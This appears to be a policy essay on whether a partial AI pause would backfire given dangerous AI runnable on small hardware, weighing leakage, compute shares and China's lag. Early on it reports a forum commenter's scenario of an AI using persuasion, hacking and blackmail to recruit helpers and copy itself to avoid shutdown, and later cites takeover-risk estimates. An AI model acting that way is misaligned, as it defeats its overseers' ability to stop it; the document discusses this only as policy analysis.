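# Would an AI pause in only some countries backfire if dangerous AI could run on small hardware?

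## The question and what its answer depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building more capable ones. An AI pause stops that work, by law or voluntarily, while existing models stay in use. Some campaigners and researchers want the European Union, the United States or both to pause without waiting for other countries. Their critics expect the work to continue in less careful places. Some critics also argue that no pause can last once dangerous AI can run on machines too small and common for any authority to monitor.

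Both objections came up in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The thread was under Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #43* (2023), a late-December issue of a weekly AI newsletter. It began with the narrower question of whether operators could always switch off a misbehaving AI. One commenter thought they could, since a model is an application on a server cluster and somebody can cut the power. Another answered that a model good at persuasion, hacking and blackmail could recruit human helpers and set up a second copy of itself before anyone noticed. The argument then turned to how much hardware the second copy would need.

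The commenter who worried about copies estimated how much hardware a dangerous AI would need, starting from a laptop. An expensive consumer laptop could already run a downloadable model close to OpenAI's GPT-3 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo would need about ten times as much hardware, and an AI close enough to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to be dangerous would need ten to ten thousand times as much as that. That came to between 100 and 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which AI models run. Tracking the data centres would be fairly easy if a dangerous AI needed 1,000 GPUs or more. It would be harder at 100, and at 10 someone could hide the server in almost any room in a developed country.

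The other commenter gave a higher estimate of the hardware needed, at about 128 H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPU) for GPT-4, perhaps 1,000 for human-level performance and 2,000 to 100,000 beyond that. Scattered home computers could not replace such a cluster, because the parts of a split model must constantly exchange large volumes of intermediate results and home internet links are too slow for that. This commenter wanted a register of every cluster able to host a dangerous model, and wanted chipmakers to leave the fast connectors off chips sold on the open market. The reply was that people had already evaded American limits on GPU exports to China through workarounds and smuggling, and would have motives to evade any such scheme.

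These figures are guesses from 2023, and neither commenter gave much support for them, but the general claim does not depend on them. Unless progress in chips and progress in methods both stall first, a dangerous AI will one day run on a machine so small that nobody can monitor every machine like it. The human brain, which weighs about a kilogram and uses about 20 watts, was offered as proof that physics allows this. A reply then asked whether, "if this is the reality", campaigning for a pause only in the EU, and maybe the US, is counterproductive.

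The respondent said "Obviously so" and added that this was why China was invited to the 2023 AI conference at Bletchley Park in Britain, and signed the agreement there, despite the political inconvenience to the British government.

That is weak support. China's presence at Bletchley suggests that the hosts thought an agreement without China was worth less, not that a pause without China is worse than no pause. The hardware premise alone doesn't show this either, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, an authority that can't find ten chips in a back room can't find them under a worldwide treaty. Even if a partial pause will eventually stop working, it does harm only if it leaves the world in a worse position when that happens. The thread contains the outline of one argument that it could. The worried commenter's next line of defence was for large, well-aligned AI systems to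 police the small ones, and countries that had paused might not have built any of these large systems.

### Running a dangerous model and training one

The thread was about running a model. Training one is a much larger job, and much of the answer depends on the distinction between the two.

In training, computers use an enormous body of text and practice tasks to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both use compute, or processing power, which researchers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total processing power.

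A rough calculation illustrates how much more hardware it takes to train a model than to run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (word fragment), so a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 can perform around 4.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 15,000 of them would need between five and six months. Running the finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold the parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so 13 chips would be enough, or a few more to leave some working room. Training the model on those 13 chips would take more than five hundred years.

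This somewhat overstates what the small machine can do. Thirteen chips run a few copies at a modest speed, and an AI that is dangerous only when thousands of copies work at once needs far more hardware. But it still seems safe to conclude that small hardware can run a given model well before it can train that model.

The order matters because somebody has to train a model before anyone can run it. Suppose running a dangerous model takes ten chips and training it still takes ten thousand. A pause covering every country with large clusters could still work if it began before anyone had trained such a model, because there would be nothing to copy onto the ten chips. But if only some countries paused, a developer elsewhere could train the model on a large cluster and then publish it or lose it to theft, after which people could run it anywhere, including in the countries that paused. Once training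 also fits on small hardware, a worldwide pause fails too. The small-hardware objection therefore applies to a partial pause earlier than to a global one, which is a better argument for the critics than anything in the thread.

Several things shift or blur the two thresholds. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute, can lower both. Users of open-weight models don't have to train them, because anyone can download the trained parameters. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This usually takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it works only while there is a stronger model to learn from. Distillation is also one channel of diffusion, the wider spread of know-how from leading developers to followers through publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

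### What counts as a partial pause, and as a backfire

Pacing is a milder policy than a pause, with rules that slow frontier AI development without stopping it. Most of the political debate in 2026 has been about joint pacing. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. American companies and policymakers feared that slowing alone would cede the lead to China. In mid-September, after new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) still described the slowdown as a proposal.

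A partial pause binds only some of the countries able to develop frontier AI. It is unilateral when one country or bloc acts alone. The thread's phrase "EU, maybe the USA" covers three policies that could have quite different effects: a pause in the EU only, in the US only, and in both. The effect of a joint pause is not the sum of the other two, because work that leaves the US under a US-only pause might go to Europe, and a joint pause prevents that move.

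Leakage is the share of the paused activity that reappears where the pause does not apply. Economists use the word similarly for factories that move abroad to escape a carbon tax.

A pause backfires if it leaves the worldwide risk of catastrophe higher than it would have been without the pause. A partial pause that achieves only a tenth of what a worldwide one would achieve may not be worth its economic cost, but it has not backfired. Many arguments about partial pauses shift between "this would not be enough" and "this would make things worse", and the second claim requires much stronger evidence.

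### Five quantities

Whether a particular partial pause helps, does nothing or backfires depends on:

1. how much frontier development the pause stops directly;
2. how much of that development moves elsewhere;
3. how much developers elsewhere slow down because they learn less from a leader that has stopped;
4. when small hardware becomes sufficient, and whether the pause changes that date;
5. what people do with any time gained.

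Simple arithmetic ties the direct effect, the leakage and the slowdown among followers together. Suppose the pausing countries do a share *s* of the world's frontier development, a fraction *L* of their paused work reappears elsewhere, and everyone outside slows by a fraction *d* for want of things to copy. If the worldwide pace was 1 before the pause, it becomes

1 − *s*(1 − *L*) − *d*(1 − *s*).

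As an illustration, if a bloc does 60 per cent of the work, a quarter of that leaks, and the others slow by 10 per cent, the pace falls to 0.51. If the bloc does only 3 per cent of the work, with the same leakage and no influence on the others, the pace falls to 0.98. On this measure, a partial pause can raise the world's pace only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning that the pause provokes more new work abroad than it stops at home. That could happen if, for example, a rival government saw an opportunity and doubled its spending, but it is a strong assumption.

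The more likely ways for a pause to do harm depend on who does the work. Suppose a unit of development is *k* times as dangerous when it moves abroad, and *L* is the share of work that leaks abroad. If we ignore the slowdown among followers, the pause raises the total danger only when *L* × *k* exceeds 1. Developers abroad would have to be more than four times as dangerous per unit of work if a quarter of the work leaks, but only more than a third more dangerous if three quarters leaks. People who disagree about partial pauses often seem to assume different values of *k*, which is very hard to measure.

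Adding up work like this also ignores who is in front, which matters a great deal if the danger comes mainly from the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system. When the leader pauses, the world's best model stops improving until another developer overtakes it. The pause therefore gains at least the catch-up time, which is the time a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. After that the follower leads, and any caution the old leader would have exercised at the front counts for less. When a bloc that was never in front pauses, it gains no catch-up time and gives up no lead.

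The fourth quantity brings back the laptop. The breakdown point is the amount of hardware below which nobody can enforce a pause any longer, because hidden use would go unnoticed. If running a dangerous model would take *N* chips today, if people can hide *h* chips, and if the need halves every *T* years, the breakdown point is

*T* × log₂(*N* / *h*)

years away. With the thread's own guesses, *h* is 10 and *N* lies between 100 and 100,000, so the need has to halve between 3.3 and 13.3 times. One commenter used a doubling of compute per dollar every two and a half years, and at that rate the wait is anything from 8 to 33 years. Halving every year would make it 3 to 13. Not knowing the size of a dangerous model to within a factor of a thousand costs about ten halvings of uncertainty, so even a perfect measurement of *T* would leave the date wide open.

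The commenters also disagreed about *T*. The one who wanted a register of clusters argued that computing can get cheaper without the hardware getting smaller. A dollar may buy twice as much computing while the job still takes many cards, a lot of electricity and special connectors, all of which are hard to hide. That seems right, so price trends are an imperfect guide to the breakdown point. The worried commenter replied that this left out algorithmic improvements, which had been outpacing chip progress for a while and shorten *T*. The same formula applies to training, with a much larger *N*.

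A pause might move this date in either direction. Developers who stop no longer contribute methods that reduce the hardware requirement, and if they also buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them quickly, so the date could come later. But a rule that caps the size of training runs and leaves other research alone could push researchers towards efficiency and make the date come sooner. If the relevant progress comes mostly from outside the pausing countries, or from consumer electronics, the date hardly changes. The critics who say that small hardware would make a pause futile usually treat the date as fixed. On that assumption, the case for a partial pause depends on what people get done before then.

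Commenters on Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* discussed what that work might be. One called it a straw man to treat the pause as a temporary measure by some countries, when its defenders meant a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation. Another could not see the difference. There may be none on the day a pause begins, but the two differ in what happens during the pause and what ends it. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes a version that lasts only until a regulator is in place, with hostile steps such as chip export limits only against countries that neither cooperate nor set up their own regulators. David Manheim proposes a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models quickly and check frontier models closely, including for whether they can hack computers or spread copies of themselves.

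A pause used to build systems for finding hidden AI projects could reduce leakage while it lasts and leave some of those systems in place afterwards. Without that work, a pause would achieve much less, and it may leave an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

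## Arguments for and against a pause in only some countries

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues against AI pauses of every kind. She thinks a worldwide pause would need a global authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. She also doubts that governments would ever agree to such a pause, since each could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. Most of her predictions therefore concern a pause in one or a few Western countries.

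### Work that moves abroad

One prediction is that a Western pause would push frontier development underground and into countries with looser rules. This assumes that developers who can't do the work at home can do it elsewhere, and that the people who carry on will be less careful than those who stop. Belrose describes several ways this could happen. Illegal labs inside the pausing countries could rent training hardware abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers could join foreign labs, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause could try to attract AI investment in the hope of leaping ahead.

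These routes are plausible, but Belrose also assumes that AI outside the pause would keep improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". So even on her account AI progress worldwide slows down, and any extra danger from relocation has to come from *k*, the relative danger of work done abroad. The researchers she has in mind already work on frontier AI, so moving them adds to the danger only if they behave worse in their new jobs. They might, because a lab staffed entirely by people who don't worry about safety has nobody to object to a reckless training run, but she doesn't estimate how much worse they would behave.

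A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* objected that the relocation claim assumes international arms control must fail, even for something Belrose agrees could be an existential risk. The objection is fair if the pause is a step towards a treaty, but it doesn't help much with the years before the treaty exists, when work could still move to countries without a pause.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a simpler version of the argument in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that a US moratorium would have no force abroad, so foreign companies and governments would continue and would gain the know-how and the jobs. That would hurt the US, but the commentary connects it to worldwide risk only by also claiming that a country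 at the forefront of AI can use what it learns there to identify and reduce the dangers.

Brookings also considered a moratorium nearly impossible to enforce at home. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few. Officials would have to rely on companies' own declarations and on whistleblowers. This objection is in tension with the one about relocation, since a company that can break the rule undetected at home has little reason to move. Critics may be right about either one, but they shouldn't count the same work as both moving abroad and continuing secretly at home.

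Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, were more optimistic about detection. They argued that companies renting out data centres probably already have enough information to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. But the big cloud providers have data centres in many countries, and customers use them remotely, so a developer can move a training run abroad without shipping any chips. If one country acts alone, they warned, providers and customers may move to places with less oversight, and high-risk projects will have a particular reason to do so. Some governments might try to attract them, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

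Heim and colleagues were writing about record-keeping and checks, which a company can comply with while it continues to operate. Under a pause, a developer can't legally stay on the frontier, so the incentive to leave the country should be stronger. Heim and colleagues did not measure how many developers would leave, and they listed the compute market's sensitivity to regulation among the subjects that still need study.

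#### Where the work could go

Besides loose rules, a country that takes in frontier development needs tens of thousands of AI chips in one place or well connected, the electricity to run them, and people who have trained large models before. The US is already among the most permissive places for technology companies, so few countries are both laxer and properly equipped. Once a country bans frontier development, every country without a ban is laxer, but few of them are equipped to host it.

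That shortage matters to different degrees in the three cases. If only the EU pauses, European developers can move to the US. Leakage could be nearly complete, but there's no strong reason to think that they would work much more dangerously there, so the worldwide risk would hardly change. If only the US pauses, much more work would have to move, and the best-equipped host would be unavailable. Europe would then be one of the natural destinations. If the US and EU pause together, Europe would be unavailable too.

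In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri argues that governments overrate the danger of talent and capital flight. Statements from companies give the fear some support. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", or developers moving to where oversight is weakest, and in one survey 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, though considering a move does not commit them to it. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri answers that Europe trails the US in technology mainly because of fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Digital regulation imposes real costs but explains much less of the gap.

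He adds some evidence that supervision can attract investment. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under its supervision. Participating firms' funding rose by 15 per cent, and they were 50 per cent more likely to raise capital.

None of this applies easily to a pause. A sandbox helps a firm enter a market, and the firm's investors are presumably paying for that prospect. A frontier developer under a pause has no such prospect until the pause ends. Abiri makes a reasonable case that licensing, testing or mild pacing would drive away less business than companies claim, but his evidence is of very little use for judging a rule that forbids the main activity.

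#### Making it harder to leave

Pausing countries could also restrict chip sales to the countries developers move to. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced AI chips only to places that apply the same oversight. The US and its allies control the manufacture of these chips, so a developer who moved outside the club would find it hard to expand. However, the club could hurt the American chip industry, and it works only while its members stay ahead in chip technology.

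For an EU-only pause, the equivalent instrument is regulation of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips. The forum post *chinscratch's quick takes* presents this as an answer to the complaint that AI firms will simply relocate. The EU has little frontier AI development to stop, so ASML may be its strongest source of leverage, but the EU doesn't fully control it. As the post concedes, the Dutch government decides on ASML's exports, and the US increasingly claims control over foreign products that contain even a small amount of American technology. Restricting new machines also wouldn't affect existing chips, so it could slow AI's growth in a new host country but couldn't prevent firms from moving there initially.

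### Losing the lead to a less careful rival

Another objection is that even if none of the pausing country's developers relocate, a rival already working on frontier AI would keep going and overtake it.

This was the main response of American officials in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "China will overlap" the US if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying the US would lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to answer for what they create, but also wanted the US to stay ahead. Amodei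 called the possibility that China and other adversaries might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

The officials' premises are that China won't stop and that the country in front gains an important and lasting advantage. If they are right, a US pause would harm the US. The conclusion that it would backfire also requires assuming that Chinese developers would be less careful in the lead than American ones.

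Johnson told reporters that companies can regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". But if the American companies all slowed down voluntarily, the lead over China would shrink by as much as it would under a law with the same effect. His objection seems to be to government compulsion, with competition from China a smaller part of it than the headline suggests. According to Reuters, he also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, while expecting Presidents Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other.

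Abiri argues that a country's lead in AI does not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the US had far more computing power and private investment. Know-how spreads quickly across borders through published methods, leaks and job changes. He concludes that countries which give up oversight for speed accept permanent risks in return for an advantage that lasts only months.

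A short US lead over China is an argument both for and against a US pause. If the US can hold its lead for only a few months anyway, it gives up little by stopping, but China may also catch up quickly. How much time a pause gains depends on why the gap is small. If Chinese developers would have made the same progress alone, a US pause gains almost no time beyond the existing gap. If they are close behind because they copy US work, they will slow down once there is nothing new to copy.

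Abiri also disputes the view that China leaves AI unregulated. Since July 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for roughly six months during its assessment. Later models cleared the process within weeks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that China would restrain dangerous AI, because the same rules require adherence to "core socialist values", and a regulator can be strict about political content without considering whether a model could escape its operators' control. It does show that the Chinese government is willing and able to delay its own companies, which matters for whether China could join a pause later.

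### The AI Futures Project's case for acting alone

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, takes the Chinese threat seriously but still recommends that the US slow down alone if it has to. In its August 2026 *How to pace the US frontier*, the group prefers an international agreement and suggests several domestic rules in the meantime, such as requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. The simplest option it presents is an outright pause, as a stopgap until the government has prepared rules that would let training resume.

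The group gives several reasons for domestic pacing despite competition from China. China might follow, since its government also wants AI development to go safely. If China doesn't follow at first, American experience with audits and compute limits would help set up an effective international regime later. If the two countries never reach an agreement, the US can speed up again before China takes the lead. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped.

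The last reason is the one that addresses Johnson's argument, because the pause would use the lead temporarily rather than give it up. For this to work, American officials must be able to see how fast Chinese developers are advancing, including any secret work, and must decide to restart early enough. The companies must also still have the staff and equipment to do so.

Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the same restart is a danger. Progress outside the pause sets a deadline for ending it, and as the deadline approaches, she argues, politicians will come under pressure to lift the restrictions all at once. A sudden restart could produce a rapid jump in capability, especially if unused hardware has piled up. So the restart, which makes a unilateral pause safe from the national-security point of view, may make it unsafe from hers. A government could reduce this conflict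 by writing into the law a gradual restart that begins well before a rival draws level. That would also use up part of the year, since the restart would have to begin while there was still some lead left.

AI Futures Project makes another argument, which critics rarely address. American companies' security is far from able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. If the companies race to build superhuman AI without fixing this, China may steal it almost as soon as they have it. Slowing down while working hard on security could therefore leave the US with a larger lead when a lead matters most. The same reasoning applies to distillation, because imitators gain less from training on the outputs of a less capable American model. This seems to be one of the stronger arguments for a US pause, provided the companies use the time to improve security. It does little to support an EU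 pause, because Europe has fewer leading models to steal.

The group expects unilateral domestic pacing to gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Its members disagree about when to begin. All of them favour aggressive pacing once AI can do the work of a company's human software engineers. Some see a clear benefit in starting today, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. The case for waiting is that a country can use up its lead only once, and time gained later, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research, is probably worth more than time gained now. But the group notes that if a country waits, its government may change its mind or recognise the right moment only after it has passed.

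### Whether other countries would follow

A country that pauses first might influence others even without an agreement. For example, if it has a large market, its rules might spread through the companies that sell there. Bradford called this the Brussels effect. A company that can't afford to leave the EU applies European rules everywhere if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two.

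This mechanism works best for rules about the product. A European requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before sale might well change the model that the same company sells in Brazil. A ban on training inside Europe would have no such effect by itself, since a company could train the model elsewhere and sell it in Europe. To extend its pause abroad, the EU would have to bar every new frontier model from its market, wherever it was trained. Developers would then weigh European revenue against the value of staying at the frontier, and the leading ones seem unlikely to choose Europe. The mechanism is therefore better suited to spreading safety standards than a pause, and it gives more influence to whichever bloc has the larger market for AI.

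Another hope is that other governments would copy a partial pause. AI Futures Project expects that early pacing would at least make later pacing easier in the US, because it sets a precedent and gives officials practice. Its effect on Beijing is harder to judge, and the first public Chinese reactions to the American debate were discouraging. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that talk of a slowdown was a way to pressure China, and that "no company will actually slow down". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance. State media choose their experts, so this shows the public line and not necessarily what officials think in private. Abiri similarly reads China's official position on AI governance as support for general principles combined with resistance to anything that might contain Chinese progress.

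An actual American halt would be much harder to dismiss than the talk Ma disbelieved, because companies would be giving up revenue and everyone could see their lead shrinking. But the Chinese suspicion also had a basis in the proposal itself. Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with calls for tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese labs. This points to a trade-off for supporters of a partial pause. The club approach reduces leakage by denying chips to countries that don't take part, but that kind of measure makes a pause look like containment. A country can weaken that impression by offering chips to any government that adopts the same rules, although a rival may not trust the offer.

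### Large AI systems as a defence against small ones

The small-hardware objection is different from the others, because it would apply even if no work moved abroad and no rival overtook anyone. Built on the LessWrong commenter's hope for large, well-aligned AI systems (ones that reliably do what their makers intend), the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some date, dangerous AI will run on machines too small and common for anyone to monitor, and a partial pause doesn't change that date.
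2. From then on, only large, well-aligned and closely monitored AI systems can contain the small ones.
3. Careful developers would have these systems ready in time if they kept working.
4. If the careful developers pause, nobody will have them ready in time.

A pause would then waste the years in which the world could have prepared. This is a serious argument, and it implies that a pause would cause harm, whereas much of what people say about small hardware implies only that a pause would be futile.

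Consider first the claim that the date is fixed. Suppose the pause lasts *P* years and postpones the date by *D* years. Suppose also that the paused developers keep up a fraction *u* of their normal progress towards a defence, by studying existing models, improving security and so on. The time between having the defence and needing it then changes by

*D* − (1 − *u*)*P*.

If a two-year pause does not delay the date when dangerous AI can run on small hardware, and all defensive work stops, two years of preparation are lost, as in the argument that a pause would backfire. If the pause delays that date by 18 months and half of the defensive work continues, it adds a net six months of preparation. A pause adds preparation time whenever the delay is longer than the preparation lost.

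A small delay isn't enough, however. If a partial pause stops only part of the world's progress in chips and methods, *D* will be a fraction of *P*. If *D* is a quarter of *P*, the paused developers would have to keep doing more than three-quarters of their normal defensive work for the pause to help.

Belrose would expect *u* to be low. She argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on the strongest models available, and that the field achieved little before 2020 because it had no general-purpose systems to study. When she wrote, a pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she already considered fairly well aligned. A pause starting now would leave them with much stronger models that nobody has finished studying. Her general point is still reasonable, and it gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, as more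 of the unanswered questions concern models that don't exist. However, researchers could have far more compute during a pause than in a race if a rule like the AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research applied.

The premise that careful developers would succeed in time is probably the weakest. A large AI system can police small ones only if its developers have solved alignment for the large one. If they haven't, they have built a more dangerous system than any that runs on a laptop, and built it sooner. AI Futures Project supposes, as an illustration, that development at full speed through the most dangerous period carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation in the US alone could lower this to around 40 per cent. These figures are not measurements, and the group stresses its uncertainty about them.

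They show how much the argument depends on its premise. Suppose every other assumption favours the argument, so that at full speed the defence is always ready before small hardware becomes dangerous, and a late defence always means catastrophe. The full-speed world then avoids catastrophe 25 per cent of the time. The slower world avoids it 60 per cent of the time if its defence is ready, so the two worlds are equally likely to avoid catastrophe when the slower world's defence is ready in 42 per cent of cases. Slower development could therefore leave the defence late more often than not and still be no worse than full speed.

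Somebody as optimistic about alignment as Belrose will reject those inputs. If full speed gives a 95 per cent chance of success and slower development gives 97 per cent, the slower world must have its defence ready in 98 per cent of cases to break even. With a threshold that high, almost any delay is a mistake. Two people who agree about the risk from AI that runs on laptops can therefore still disagree about the pause if they differ on how hard it is to align a large system.

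It is also far from clear that a large aligned system could contain the small ones. Mowshowitz's *AI #43* argues that if technology will one day let many people cause devastation, the only options are to prevent the AI that would enable this, to stop it from spreading, or to monitor and control people to a rather extreme degree. Large defensive systems would do some of their work without extreme monitoring, such as finding and repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them. They would have much more trouble with a pathogen that has already been released, because a vaccine takes time to make and deliver, however capable the system that designs it. If the defence has to watch every computer in the world, whoever runs it has the kind of power that Belrose fears giving the enforcers of a global pause.

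Finally, how much a partial pause would weaken the defence against rogue AI depends on which countries pause. An EU-only pause would leave the largest American developers free to continue, so little defensive work would be lost. A US-only or joint pause would stop many of the developers most likely to build the defence, leaving the work largely to China. Chinese developers would have their own reasons to want protection from rogue AI, but they would start from further behind, and the paused countries would have to rely on a defence they did not control.

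## Who holds the chips, the researchers and the know-how

The amount of frontier development a partial pause would directly stop depends on how much of it takes place in the pausing countries. Companies keep most of that work private, so researchers usually estimate computing capacity instead, using chip sales, customs records and lists of large data centres. These estimates are only a rough guide to frontier development because much of the capacity is used to serve customers rather than build new models.

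### Where the computing capacity is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The US had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China had 15 per cent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave similar figures of 77 and 12 per cent. A newer estimate, from October 2026, comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. It uses customs records and figures for Chinese chip production, and puts 72 per cent of the AI compute since 2022 in the US and about 10 per cent in China.

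The remaining 18 per cent covers the EU, Britain, the Gulf states, Japan, Southeast Asia and everywhere else. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG, puts the EU's share below 5 per cent and the combined share of all other countries outside the US and China at 5 per cent. On those figures, the Gulf states have at most 5 per cent. The chart shows a smaller share outside the US and China than the customs records do, so the EU and the Gulf may each have somewhat more than it suggests. But the EU would need more than half of the 18 per cent to match China.

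Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on whether they count smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median estimate of 660,000. The world total was a little over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Counting smuggled chips would therefore raise the Chinese share to about 10 per cent, or 16 per cent at the top of the range.

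Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Most of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A pause that applies to data centres in a country would therefore stop different work from one that applies to companies based there.

### Where the researchers come from

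Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. 80,000 Hours says that more than half did their undergraduate degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. These figures describe where people came from and studied, which may not be where they work now.

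SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the US has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, while China tries to attract Chinese-born researchers back. Fewer arrivals don't mean that people already in the US have left, but a US-only pause could lead some to leave, because experienced people would have no frontier work while Chinese employers were recruiting. China has about a seventh of the US's computing capacity, so the loss of researchers to China would probably matter less than their numbers suggest.

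### What each pause would cover

An EU-only pause would directly cover less than 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity, on MUFG's figure, and probably an even smaller share of frontier development. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by Poleg, charts a database of notable models by country, and the US and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral in France, has also been well behind the leaders. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's capability index, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 147.

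Europe matters more as a place to rent computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent it there, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. An EU pause would close this option to Moonshot if it covered every data centre on EU territory, but not if it applied only to European companies. Closing it may be the most useful thing an EU-only pause could do directly.

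A US-only pause would cover nearly three-quarters of the computing capacity. It would also stop the leading developers, because Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the US. Epoch's index lists Google's Gemini models as both American and British, so a US law would also have to cover Google's work in London.

A joint pause would add at most a few percentage points to the US share, so its main advantage would still be stopping developers from relocating to the EU. They could move to Britain, Norway or the Gulf states instead.

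### How far behind Chinese models are

After a US pause, most of the remaining frontier work would be in China, so it matters how far Chinese developers are behind American ones and how much of their progress comes from American work.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 in November 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed nearly seven months earlier. Since 2023, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

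Any single reading of the lag could be off by a couple of months. The American frontier on this index rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025, which is less than one point a month, while the margin of error on one model's score is often two points or more either way. The average is more reliable, but it uses public release dates, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that figure is the writer's guess.

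Some other measures make the lead look tiny. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Chatbot Arena, with scores of 1,503 and 1,464, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a difference of 39 points means that users prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is useful for comparing the models in everyday chat, but it is weak evidence of how long a Chinese developer would need to match the best American model at hacking or AI research.

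### How much Chinese developers owe to American work

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be if they couldn't copy American models. As ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe it, the argument goes as follows:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad.
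2. Going by how capability has risen with compute in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
3. The lead on the capability index is only about 6.5 months.
4. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months for the Chinese developers, or half of the lead they would otherwise face.

Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation recovers the equivalent of two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

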